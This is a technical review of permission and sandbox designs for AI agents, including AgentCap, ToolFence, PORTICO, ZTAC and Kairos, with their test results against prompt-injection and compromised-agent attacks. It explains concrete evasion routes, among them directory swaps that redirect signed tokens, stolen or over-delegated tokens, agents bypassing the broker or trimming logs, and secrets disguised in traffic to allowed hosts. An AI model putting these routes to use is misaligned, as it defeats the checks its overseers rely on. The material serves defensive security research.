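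### What AgentCap's tests measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark for prompt injection. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how often the agent completed the user's task while under attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Tasks completed without AgentCap | Tasks completed with AgentCap |
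|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

The researchers ran each condition once. Without an attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. Issuing and verifying a token added a negligible delay of about 0.15 milliseconds in total.

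Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o asked only for a text reply, which a gate on tool calls can't block. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or passed a value through a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted. The defence therefore depends on how well someone writes the policy. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze them before the test. A developer whose users can ask for anything doesn't have a list of tasks like that.

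That may also explain part of AgentCap's advantage over Progent, in which the model writes the policy at runtime. Under attack, GPT-4o agents completed 74.9% of tasks with AgentCap and 59.6% with Progent.

The attacks in both benchmarks plant instructions for the model to follow. They don't redirect a path or edit a record after the policy engine has issued a token, so the results don't measure resistance to check-use races.

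### Rules for the source of each argument

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) makes the source of each argument part of the permission. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model writes the permissions using only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. Each permission covers a tool and an effect, such as a payment, and usually limits the number of uses.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to the account named in the March bill. The amount is *attested*, so it must equal the value in the user's request. The recipient is *derived*, so it must appear in the output of a specified tool, in this case the one that reads the bill. A payment note could be *free*, which lets the agent choose any text. Ordinary code checks every call against these rules. If a useful step has no permission, another model can review the step and add a permission for it.

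The argument rules account for much of the protection. On a benchmark that combines injected text with poisoned agent memory, attacks on Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% without these rules. ToolFence was least effective against attacks that spread their instructions over many records that an agent reads during a long task. These succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max.

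Li and colleagues also tested which limits stopped which of 285 unauthorised calls. Restricting the tool stopped 31, and checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23. Limiting a permission to one stage of the task stopped 113 more, and limiting the number of times it could be used stopped a further 113. The researchers had added wrong-stage and repeated calls to the test, so these counts don't show how common each problem is in practice.

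All five calls that got through came from one task, in which the user's own request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. The number came from an approved source, so a source check could not reject it.

### A valid signature on a redirected path

Suppose a policy engine like AgentCap's issues this token for the write to `reports/summary.txt`:

```
agent:     coder-1
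session:   83
action:    write
resource:  "reports/summary.txt"
intent:    write_report
expires:   30 seconds after issue
uses:      1
signature: (computed over all the lines above)
```

Before the agent presents the token, a background process replaces `reports` with a link to an outside directory. The gateway confirms that the signature is valid, the token has a use left, and the call matches the action and resource. It then forwards the call to the file tool, which opens the path and overwrites the outside file. The signature check doesn't detect the change because the background process altered only the directory, not the signed string.

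A short expiry time gives little protection against this, because a process can swap a directory in far less than 30 seconds.

ToolFence's derived values have a similar weakness. If someone redirects the March bill's path to another file, the recipient still comes from the approved tool's output and so passes the source check.

Replacing the text with a handle doesn't necessarily help either. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, which gives the model an *opaque handle*, an identifier with no meaning outside the server that issued it. The server keeps a record of what each handle permits. The handle looks more like a descriptor, but in the paper's main example the record contains the path `src/serialization.py`, which a tool still has to open. The agent can't edit that path, but another process can change which file it refers to.

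To prevent redirection, the gateway has to reach the approved object directly, or test something about the object as it acts.

| What the permission refers to | Effect after a change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A descriptor that the gateway keeps open | The gateway still uses the original file | The file's contents can change |
| A record's identifier and version | The service refuses the write | The service must test the version as part of the write |
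| A hash of the approved contents | The gateway refuses different contents | The gateway must use the bytes it hashed |
| A path that the gateway itself resolves and opens | The gateway applies its rules to the file it opened | The path may lead to a different file that the rules also allow |

The gateway can open the file when it issues the token, keep the file descriptor in its own table, and put a random identifier for that entry in the token. The token can't contain the descriptor itself, because the number would be meaningless in another process. The token works only at that gateway and only while the file stays open.

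A permission can also include a condition to test at the time of use. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a permission to shut down one cloud server within a set period, with an obligation to recheck its traffic first. The server's identifier fixes the target, and the traffic check tests whether the reason for shutting it down still holds. Traffic could start again just after the check, so the shutdown needs to follow it as closely as the cloud service allows.

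### Resources acquired during a task

Sometimes the object doesn't exist yet when the runtime has to allow or refuse the call. An agent might order a cloud server, open an account or obtain an access key, and the runtime can check the order but not what the provider will deliver. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The payment and delivery pass every check, but the server comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks.

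The paper proposes a second decision after delivery. A broker quarantines the new resource so the agent can't use it. The broker then reads the provider's authenticated records to check what the resource can actually do, and activates it only if that fits the task's limits. The agent receives a handle, and the broker keeps the credential.

In this design, the decision depends on the object delivered rather than its description in the order. Resources are also counted by who actually controls them, so an agent allowed one worker can't obtain four free ones by registering under different names. A refunded resource still counts toward the limit if its old credential still works.

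In a test that connected MCP calls to Docker, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The researchers had defined all the cases in advance, so the test is better evidence that the prototype follows its rules than that the rules suit real cloud providers. The broker also needs complete and reliable records from the provider, and it leaves the resource in quarantine when they are missing or unclear.

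### When the permission changes

A token that points to the right object can still be out of date if the issuer has revoked the permission. The issuer can cancel the permission in its own records at once, but this doesn't change the signed token. A service that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until it expires.

PORTICO withdraws a permission when the subtask that needed it ends. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one source file and then has to change a second one. The agent requests access, and PORTICO grants it because the task's rules allow for that step. When the tests pass, PORTICO revokes the handles for the second file and removes them from the options it shows the model.

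Only trusted events, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by a person, can end a subtask. If the model writes that it has finished, the subtask stays open. Each handle belongs to one grant, so an old handle stays invalid even if the agent later regains access to the same file.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions but never revoked them. After the subtasks had ended, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a permission, while the other version allowed all ten. This follows from the design. Less obviously, both versions completed the same tasks, so revocation didn't interfere with the work.

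Hiding unavailable options also reduced the number of forbidden actions the model proposed. In four test tasks, it proposed 67 with PORTICO's narrow list of options and 84 with a broad one. PORTICO blocked all of them in both cases.

A write that PORTICO has already allowed can still finish after the subtask ends. To prevent this, the system has to process requests one at a time, as the tested version did, or check the handle again immediately before the write. Someone also has to write the rules for each task, and PORTICO will enforce them even if they are too broad.

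Revoking an agent's access doesn't remove the information it has already read. Parakhin (2026) points out in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context afterwards.

### Limiting time or limiting uses

Parakhin compares a token to a cached copy of a permission, which can go out of date when the original changes. If an agent makes r calls a second and the token lasts T seconds, the agent can make up to r × T calls after the permission is revoked. If the token allows only n uses, the agent can make at most n calls, however fast it works.

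At 100 calls a second, a token that lasts 60 seconds allows up to 6,000 unauthorised calls, while a token with 50 uses allows at most 50. Parakhin simulated this case along with two other methods, with the agent making 100 calls per abstract tick instead of per second.

| Method | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|
| The token expires after 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| The agent checks for revocation every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
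| The issuer notifies the agent, which takes 5 ticks | 500 |
| The token allows 50 uses | 50 |

These results match the formulas exactly because the simulated agent worked at a constant rate and the issuer revoked the permission at the start. They confirm the arithmetic but aren't measurements of a real system.

Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second shouldn't hold tokens that expire only by time. Many agents are much slower because they wait for a model between calls. At the 1.7 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured between dependent calls, an agent makes about 35 calls a minute, so a 60-second token expires before a 50-use one. Use limits also showed no advantage in Parakhin's simulation of slower banking agents, where they allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls, compared with 29.9 for expiry by time.

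A capability token should have both a use limit and a time limit, and expire when it reaches either one. This caps the damage the token can do. If an agent stops overnight with most of its uses left, the token still expires because of the time limit.

A lower use limit makes the agent contact the issuer more often. A limit of 50 uses adds a round trip to 2% of calls, and a limit of 10 adds one to 10% of calls. The limit caps the number of calls but not the harm each one does, since deleting a database may take only one call.

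The gateway also has to check and reduce the count in one step, so that two simultaneous calls can't both take the last use. ToolFence does this by reserving a use as part of its check. If it is unclear whether a call took effect, ToolFence keeps that use reserved until the outcome is known, so the agent can't repeat a payment by retrying.

AgentCap's gateway checks for revocation on every call, so it can reject a revoked token before the token expires or runs out of uses. Expiry and use limits are still useful when a revocation reaches the gateway late. They matter most for services that verify tokens without contacting the issuer.

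### Theft, delegation and broad credentials

A signed token is only text, so if an agent writes one to a log, anyone who reads the log can steal it. AgentCap ties each token to one agent and session, and its gateway checks who presents it. This works only if the agent has a reliable way to prove its identity, such as a key that the thief doesn't have. Making tokens short-lived and single-use also limits what a thief can do with them. None of these measures stops an attacker who controls the agent through injected text, because that attacker can use the agent's own tokens.

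Delegation to other agents could spread permissions beyond the original task. In AgentCap, an agent can pass on a token only for the same action and resource. The new token cannot allow more uses or expire later than the agent's own, and it must allow fewer further delegations. The gateway verifies every delegation back to the original token and checks that none has been revoked. In tests, it rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated permissions or reuse them in another session. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports that a similar design by Prakash rejected all 600 attacks in its tests.

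These rules compare each token with the one it came from, which doesn't by itself limit the total number of uses across all tokens. An agent whose token allows 50 uses could give 50 to each of three workers unless the gateway deducts them from a shared count. Delegation also makes it riskier to identify resources by strings, because `reports/summary.txt` may lead to a different file in the worker's workspace.

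Revoking a delegated permission can be complicated when an agent received it from two sources. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes VERA, which records delegations as a graph. When someone withdraws one delegation, an agent keeps its access only if another independent route still authorises it.

Many services can't use narrow tokens. An email provider, for example, may accept only a key that gives access to the whole account. The usual solution is to give the key to a trusted intermediary, which checks the agent's narrow token and then makes the request itself. Zhou and Zhang cite SUDP, in which the intermediary also ties a user's approval to a standard description of the operation. If no intermediary can keep a credential away from the agent, *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* recommends not activating the resource.

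This arrangement fails if the agent can find the key elsewhere, for example in a settings file that its shell can read. It also gives the intermediary access to the whole account while the agent chooses the names in each request, so the intermediary can become a confused deputy. The email provider can't catch this mistake because it receives only a valid key. The intermediary must therefore resolve each name to an object and apply the token's limits to that object before using the key.

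## A broker that resolves before it decides

A protection for one kind of target can fail if the agent can reach that target another way. Opening files safely doesn't help if a script can read the same files, and an approval record is useless if the agent can edit it. Commey's broker is part of Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a design published in October 2026 that combines protections for files, network addresses, programs and approvals. ZTAC appears to be the most complete design of its kind with published attack tests.

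ZTAC bases each decision on the object that the operation will use, and then uses only that object. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the model, the agent runtime and any code the agent runs, and may have planted files in the project before the session. It trusts the kernel and its sandbox, the broker, the person who writes the policy and the person who reviews requests.

### The six stages of a request

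The table shows how the broker handles a request to write `reports/summary.txt`.

| Stage | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Authenticate | Checks who signed the request and that nobody has sent it before |
| Resolve | Follows any links and identifies the file by its path in the workspace and its inode |
| Decide | Applies the policy to that file: allow, require approval or deny |
| Gate | Holds a request that needs approval until the agent presents a matching one |
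| Execute | Reaches the directory through descriptors, confirms the file's identity and replaces the file |
| Record | Adds the outcome to a signed log |

Each agent runs in a *cell*, a sandboxed process with its own private key, and signs its requests with that key. Signatures are needed even on a single computer because any process belonging to the same user can connect to the broker, and one agent must not be able to act as another. Every request also contains the time and a random number. The broker rejects requests that are more than 30 seconds old or repeat a number it has already seen, so a captured request cannot be replayed. It saves each number to disk before continuing, so this protection survives a restart.

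The broker resolves a name before it consults the policy, so it applies the rule for `.env` to a request for a link that points to `.env`, and the reviewer sees the name `.env`. The broker logs the agent's stated reason for each request but never uses it to make a decision.

The default policy has 26 path rules and allows any workspace path that matches none of them. If no rule covers a sensitive file in the workspace, the other five stages do not protect it.

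The broker writes a log entry before and after each allowed operation. If it can't write the first entry, it doesn't run the operation. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry invalidates every later one. Deleting only the newest entries leaves a shorter but valid log, so detecting the deletion requires comparing the log with a later hash or receipt kept elsewhere.

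### Why the agent has no direct access

The cell's sandbox lets the agent load its own program and the system libraries, read its key, and connect to the broker. The agent can't open the files in its own project, use the network, or start another program. It can still read file metadata, which reveals whether a path exists and how large the file is. Calls to the model also go through the broker, which permits the model provider as a destination.

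Commey decided against letting the agent read its project directly, although this would be faster, because the policy has to control reads of sensitive files.

In one test, removing the agent's own sandbox while leaving the broker unchanged raised the number of successful attacks from 2 to 12. The broker's checks were still correct, but in all ten additional cases the agent process bypassed the broker, for example by cutting entries from the log.

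Even a checker with mathematical proofs needs this kind of isolation. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorisation system whose core functions have proofs written in Lean. The boundary around that core relies on the identity of objects inside one Python process, which doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. The proofs are useful if the agent can only propose tool calls, but an agent that can run its own code in the same process may be able to bypass the checker.

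### One policy for the broker and its programs

The broker can check a request to read a file, but it can't check each file that a Python script opens. A sandbox around the script has to do that, and its rules can easily conflict with the broker's. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a coding agent whose vendor states that its permission rules and its sandbox cover different operations. This division is safe as long as every access goes through one of the checks, but on some routes in that agent, neither check ran.

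ZTAC avoids separate rule sets by generating the sandbox profile from the broker's own path rules each time it starts a program. The profile is deliberately stricter than those rules in three ways.

A running program has no way to request approval, so the sandbox denies whatever the broker would hold for a reviewer. For example, an agent can't read `.env` from a script, even though a reviewer could approve a direct request to read it.

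A rule that restricts reading a file also prevents programs from writing to it. Otherwise, a program could rename a protected file, which the kernel treats as a write, and then read it under a name that no rule covers.

Programs also can't create, rename or remove a directory that a restricting rule names, because renaming a directory changes the path of everything inside it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes much the same requirement for agent sandboxes, because a sandbox rule describes a path and not a file. For every denied path, it recommends also blocking attempts to create, rename or remove that path or any of its parents, even if they don't exist yet.

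Commey tested the broker and the sandbox on 52 combinations of path and access. Every result matched the one specified in advance, including three cases in which the two were meant to differ. The rules may still be incomplete, and if the policy omits a file, the omission now applies in both the broker and the sandbox.

Git needs an exception because it has to write to its own `.git` directory, which the policy closes to everything else. The broker compensates by fixing the location of the repository and overriding 14 configuration settings. As a result, an agent can commit its work but can't use git to fetch or push over the network.

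### What the attack tests found

Commey wrote 74 attacks in seven categories. Before each attack, the test restored the workspaces and filled them with unique marker strings in place of real secrets. Afterwards it checked for actual effects, such as a marker in a server's log or a changed file outside the workspace, and did not count the broker's own reply as evidence. When an attack planted a file for another tool to run later, the test usually ran that tool outside the sandbox. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive program, so for these it checked only that the planted file was in place.

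Scripts, rather than a language model, sent the attacks. This fits the assumption that the agent is already compromised, and it separates failures of the broker from failures to persuade a model.

The comparison included two simpler defences. The tool allowlist accepted approved hosts, approved git subcommands and relative paths without `..`, but didn't resolve links or ask for approval. The command sandbox added limits on the programs the agent started. They could read any file but write only to the workspace and a temporary directory, and they had no network access. With no defence, all 74 attacks succeeded.

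The table gives the number of successful attacks, with the number held for a reviewer in brackets.

| Category | Attacks | Tool allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC without the agent's sandbox | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
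| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct action by the agent process | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 12 (13) | 2 (14) |

The totals slightly exaggerate the difference. The last three categories contain 21 attacks on features that the simpler defences don't have, such as signed requests and an approval queue, so those defences were bound to lose all of them. On the other 53 attacks, the allowlist lost 45 and the allowlist with a command sandbox lost 35. Full ZTAC lost 2 and held 13, so its advantage is still large.

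The lack of approval prompts also makes the simpler defences look worse than many real products, which ask the user about some actions. A product with prompts might have held for approval some of the 56 attacks that got past the command sandbox. If held attacks don't count as blocked, ZTAC blocked 58 of the 74 attacks and the command sandbox configuration blocked 18.

Ten of the attacks reproduce incidents that others disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist let all ten through and the command sandbox configuration let six through, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three. These ten are a fairer test than the rest because Commey didn't invent them, but they are still reconstructions, run against ZTAC rather than the products that had the flaws.

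The full system's two losses were the disguised secrets sent to a permitted address, which checks on the destination can't stop.

### What each defence contributed

Commey also removed defences from the full system to see which additional attacks would then succeed.

| Defence removed | Additional successes |
|---|---|
| Approval requirement | 18 |
| The agent's own sandbox | 10 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for programs | 7 |
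| Resolving files before applying the rules | 5 |
| Request signatures | 3 |
| Strict rules for ports and redirects | 3 |
| Protection against repeated requests | 2 |
| Scanning of whole web requests for secrets | 2 |
| Object and repository state in approvals | 2 |
| Sandbox for programs | 2 |
| Git-specific checks | 1 |
| Descriptor walk | 0 |
| Ban on creating processes | 0 |
| Git-specific checks and sandbox for programs | 5 |
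| Descriptor walk and ban on creating processes | 1 |

The approval requirement made the largest difference, though partly by definition. Five of the 18 attacks misuse an approval, for example by presenting it twice, so they succeed automatically when nothing needs approval. The other 13 are requests that the full system holds for a person to review, because the broker correctly identifies a sensitive file or action but cannot tell whether the user wants it.

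Removing either the descriptor walk or the process ban lets no attacks through, because the other still stops the suite's only directory-swap attack. The git checks and the sandbox also overlap. Removing one of them lets through one attack and removing the other lets through two, but removing both lets through five, because either defence alone stops the remaining two.

The figure for the program sandbox is too low for another reason. Without the sandbox, the broker refuses to run Python or any other interpreter, which blocks the attacks that use scripts. Removing the sandbox instead reduces the number of ordinary operations completed from 43 to 35 out of 46.

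The seven attacks in the third row show the limits of confining programs to a workspace. The sandbox remained but no longer applied the rules for individual files, so scripts could read passwords inside the project and write files for other tools to run.

All these counts depend on how many variants of each attack the suite contains. Request signatures stopped three attacks and the git checks stopped one, but that doesn't mean forged requests are three times as common in practice.

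### Flaws in the broker itself

Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while writing the attacks and reviewing the code. Seven were gaps between a name and an object, the problem ZTAC is meant to solve. Two let an approval cover something the reviewer hadn't seen, and one was the directory swap. Another two involved aliases, created by letter case and hard links.

In the sixth case, the sandbox protected the files below a directory such as `.github` but not the directory's own name. A program could prepare files in an unprotected directory and then rename it to `.github`, so the profile now protects the directories as well.

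The seventh flaw was that the broker didn't escape special characters when it wrote file names into a sandbox profile, so part of a file name could become a rule and widen what the sandbox allowed. The fixed version escapes every path, and direct requests can no longer contain control characters. The remaining flaw was an ordinary bug in which a setting meant to disable external comparison tools made `git diff` fail.

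Each of the seven mistakes was in a check that the design had treated as an internal detail. They occurred even though ZTAC has only 3,164 lines of trusted code, not counting libraries, and its author was looking for this kind of mistake. Developers who build a similar broker are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The flaws also limit what the attack results can prove. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation and added most of them to the attack suite, so the score shows that the system withstands the problems its author knew about. Extending the suite kept turning up new aliases, so an outsider with a new set of attacks would probably find more.

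### Lost functions and added time

Commey tested ordinary use with 46 single operations on a small Python project, such as editing files, running tests and making commits. ZTAC completed 43 and produced 8 approval prompts. The three failures were starting a subprocess, creating a virtual environment and reading a protected settings file from Python. Both simpler defences completed all 46 operations.

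ZTAC did worse on complete workflows. It finished four of seven, including writing and committing a feature and generating a report. It failed to set up a virtual environment, to run a build that starts another process, and to commit edits with `git commit -a`. One refused step is enough to end a workflow, so the 43 out of 46 figure overstates how usable the system is.

A less strict rule could allow child processes as long as they all end with the request that started them. On Unix, a process can leave its original process group, so ending the group doesn't guarantee that every child process ends. Linux control groups track every descendant, but the macOS prototype can't use them.

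An empty request takes a median of 4.0 milliseconds. Authentication takes about 3.6 of these, mostly to save the request's random number to disk. Keeping the numbers in memory would be faster, but an attacker could then repeat a request after a restart. For the programs tested, the added time ranges from 8.5 milliseconds for a trivial command to 18.4 for Python, which checks many paths as it starts.

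These delays hardly matter to an agent that waits more than a second for each model response, but they add up when an agent reads many files. One agent can make about 200 small reads a second, so reading 10,000 files one by one would take around 50 seconds. Several agents sharing a broker can make only about 300 reads a second in total, because the broker handles one request at a time. A long-running program therefore blocks every other agent until it finishes.

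### How far the results carry

All the results come from one author, who designed the system, wrote the attacks and chose the workload. The only test project was small, so the measured delays understate the time the hard-link scan would add in a large repository.

The simpler defences imitate deployed products without running them, and real agents can be stronger or weaker than these imitations. In tests by Li and colleagues, for example, Gemini CLI's file tool resolved links, which the allowlist here doesn't do. The 66 and 56 successful attacks are therefore results for two kinds of defence, not for particular products.

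No off-the-shelf agent has run in ZTAC's tests either. To use one, a developer would have to replace its tools with calls to the broker. The scripted operations also can't show how a model would react to refusals. It might find a permitted way to finish the task, or waste many calls on more refused attempts.

Commey's prototype runs only on macOS and uses a sandbox interface that Apple marks as deprecated. On Linux, the agent's own sandbox would be fairly easy to reproduce with Landlock, but it grants access to whole directories and can't exclude a file such as `.env` inside one. A Linux version would need to give programs a view of the project that omits its protected files, or use a supervisor like the one in Sandlock.

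Sandlock would bring some advantages. Wang and Zheng ran `make`, `node` and `pytest` in it unmodified. It also looks up each permitted host name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses only the addresses it finds then, whereas ZTAC matches hosts by name. But Sandlock trusts the agent runtime that starts it, and ZTAC treats the runtime as hostile, so the two can't simply be combined.

ZTAC also doesn't apply its own rule everywhere. It binds programs and working directories only by path, and it doesn't protect its writes against the developer's editor. All agents on one broker share the same rules for network destinations, so separating sensitive data from outside access requires separate brokers.

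Nobody appears to have replicated the results as of early December 2026. Commey has published the code, the attacks and the raw results, and a single script repeats the evaluation on a Mac.

### Comparable brokers

Other designs also separate the model's request from the action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) sets out a reference architecture in which the model's output can take effect only after passing fixed checks. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents working software that separates proposing an action from executing it, but claims no formal safety guarantees.

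Kairos (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ZTAC and addresses two of its weaknesses. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and checks the file and network operations that cross the machine's boundary. These checks also cover child processes, because their effects have to cross the same boundary.

Kairos can also postpone a decision. Suppose an untrusted guide tells the agent to install a git hook. Kairos keeps the new file in a temporary layer that only the agent can see, while the agent continues working. If the hook later tries to send away a private key, the policy blocks the request, and a language model or person reviewing the held file has good reason to discard it. ZTAC's reviewer has to judge the same file before the hook has run. But holding a write lengthens the check-use gap, so the project may have changed by the time the monitor releases the file.

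On the AgentDojo benchmark, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without a defence. When Kairos refused everything its policy couldn't approve, completion fell to 42.7%, with no clear gain in security. These results come from live models and are better evidence about everyday use than ZTAC's scripts. But like AgentCap's results on the same benchmark, they don't measure resistance to check-use races. Kairos adds about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a web request.

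*AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls before the kernel runs them and queries a language model about any that its prepared profile doesn't cover. It stores the answers for the rest of the session and can extend permission for one resource to everything under the same parent. This saves time, but a stored answer that refers to a path can become wrong if the path later leads to a different target.

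ZTAC depends on the kernel that runs the agent, so an agent that takes over that kernel can escape. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence by placing the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines with hardware-protected memory. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own. The supervisor's machine provides both, and it resolves every path within the shared directory without following links out of it. Unmodified agents such as OpenClaw can run this way.

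In tests with OpenClaw on 12 tasks, Airlock increased the average time per task by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Local work took 33% longer, but most of each task was spent waiting for the model. An optional log holds back each new encrypted web connection until an outside service has stored a record of it, which adds about a quarter of a second per connection. The researchers used a development board that imitates the necessary hardware, because no suitable processor was on sale. They measured Airlock's speed but argued for its security through a written analysis of the design.
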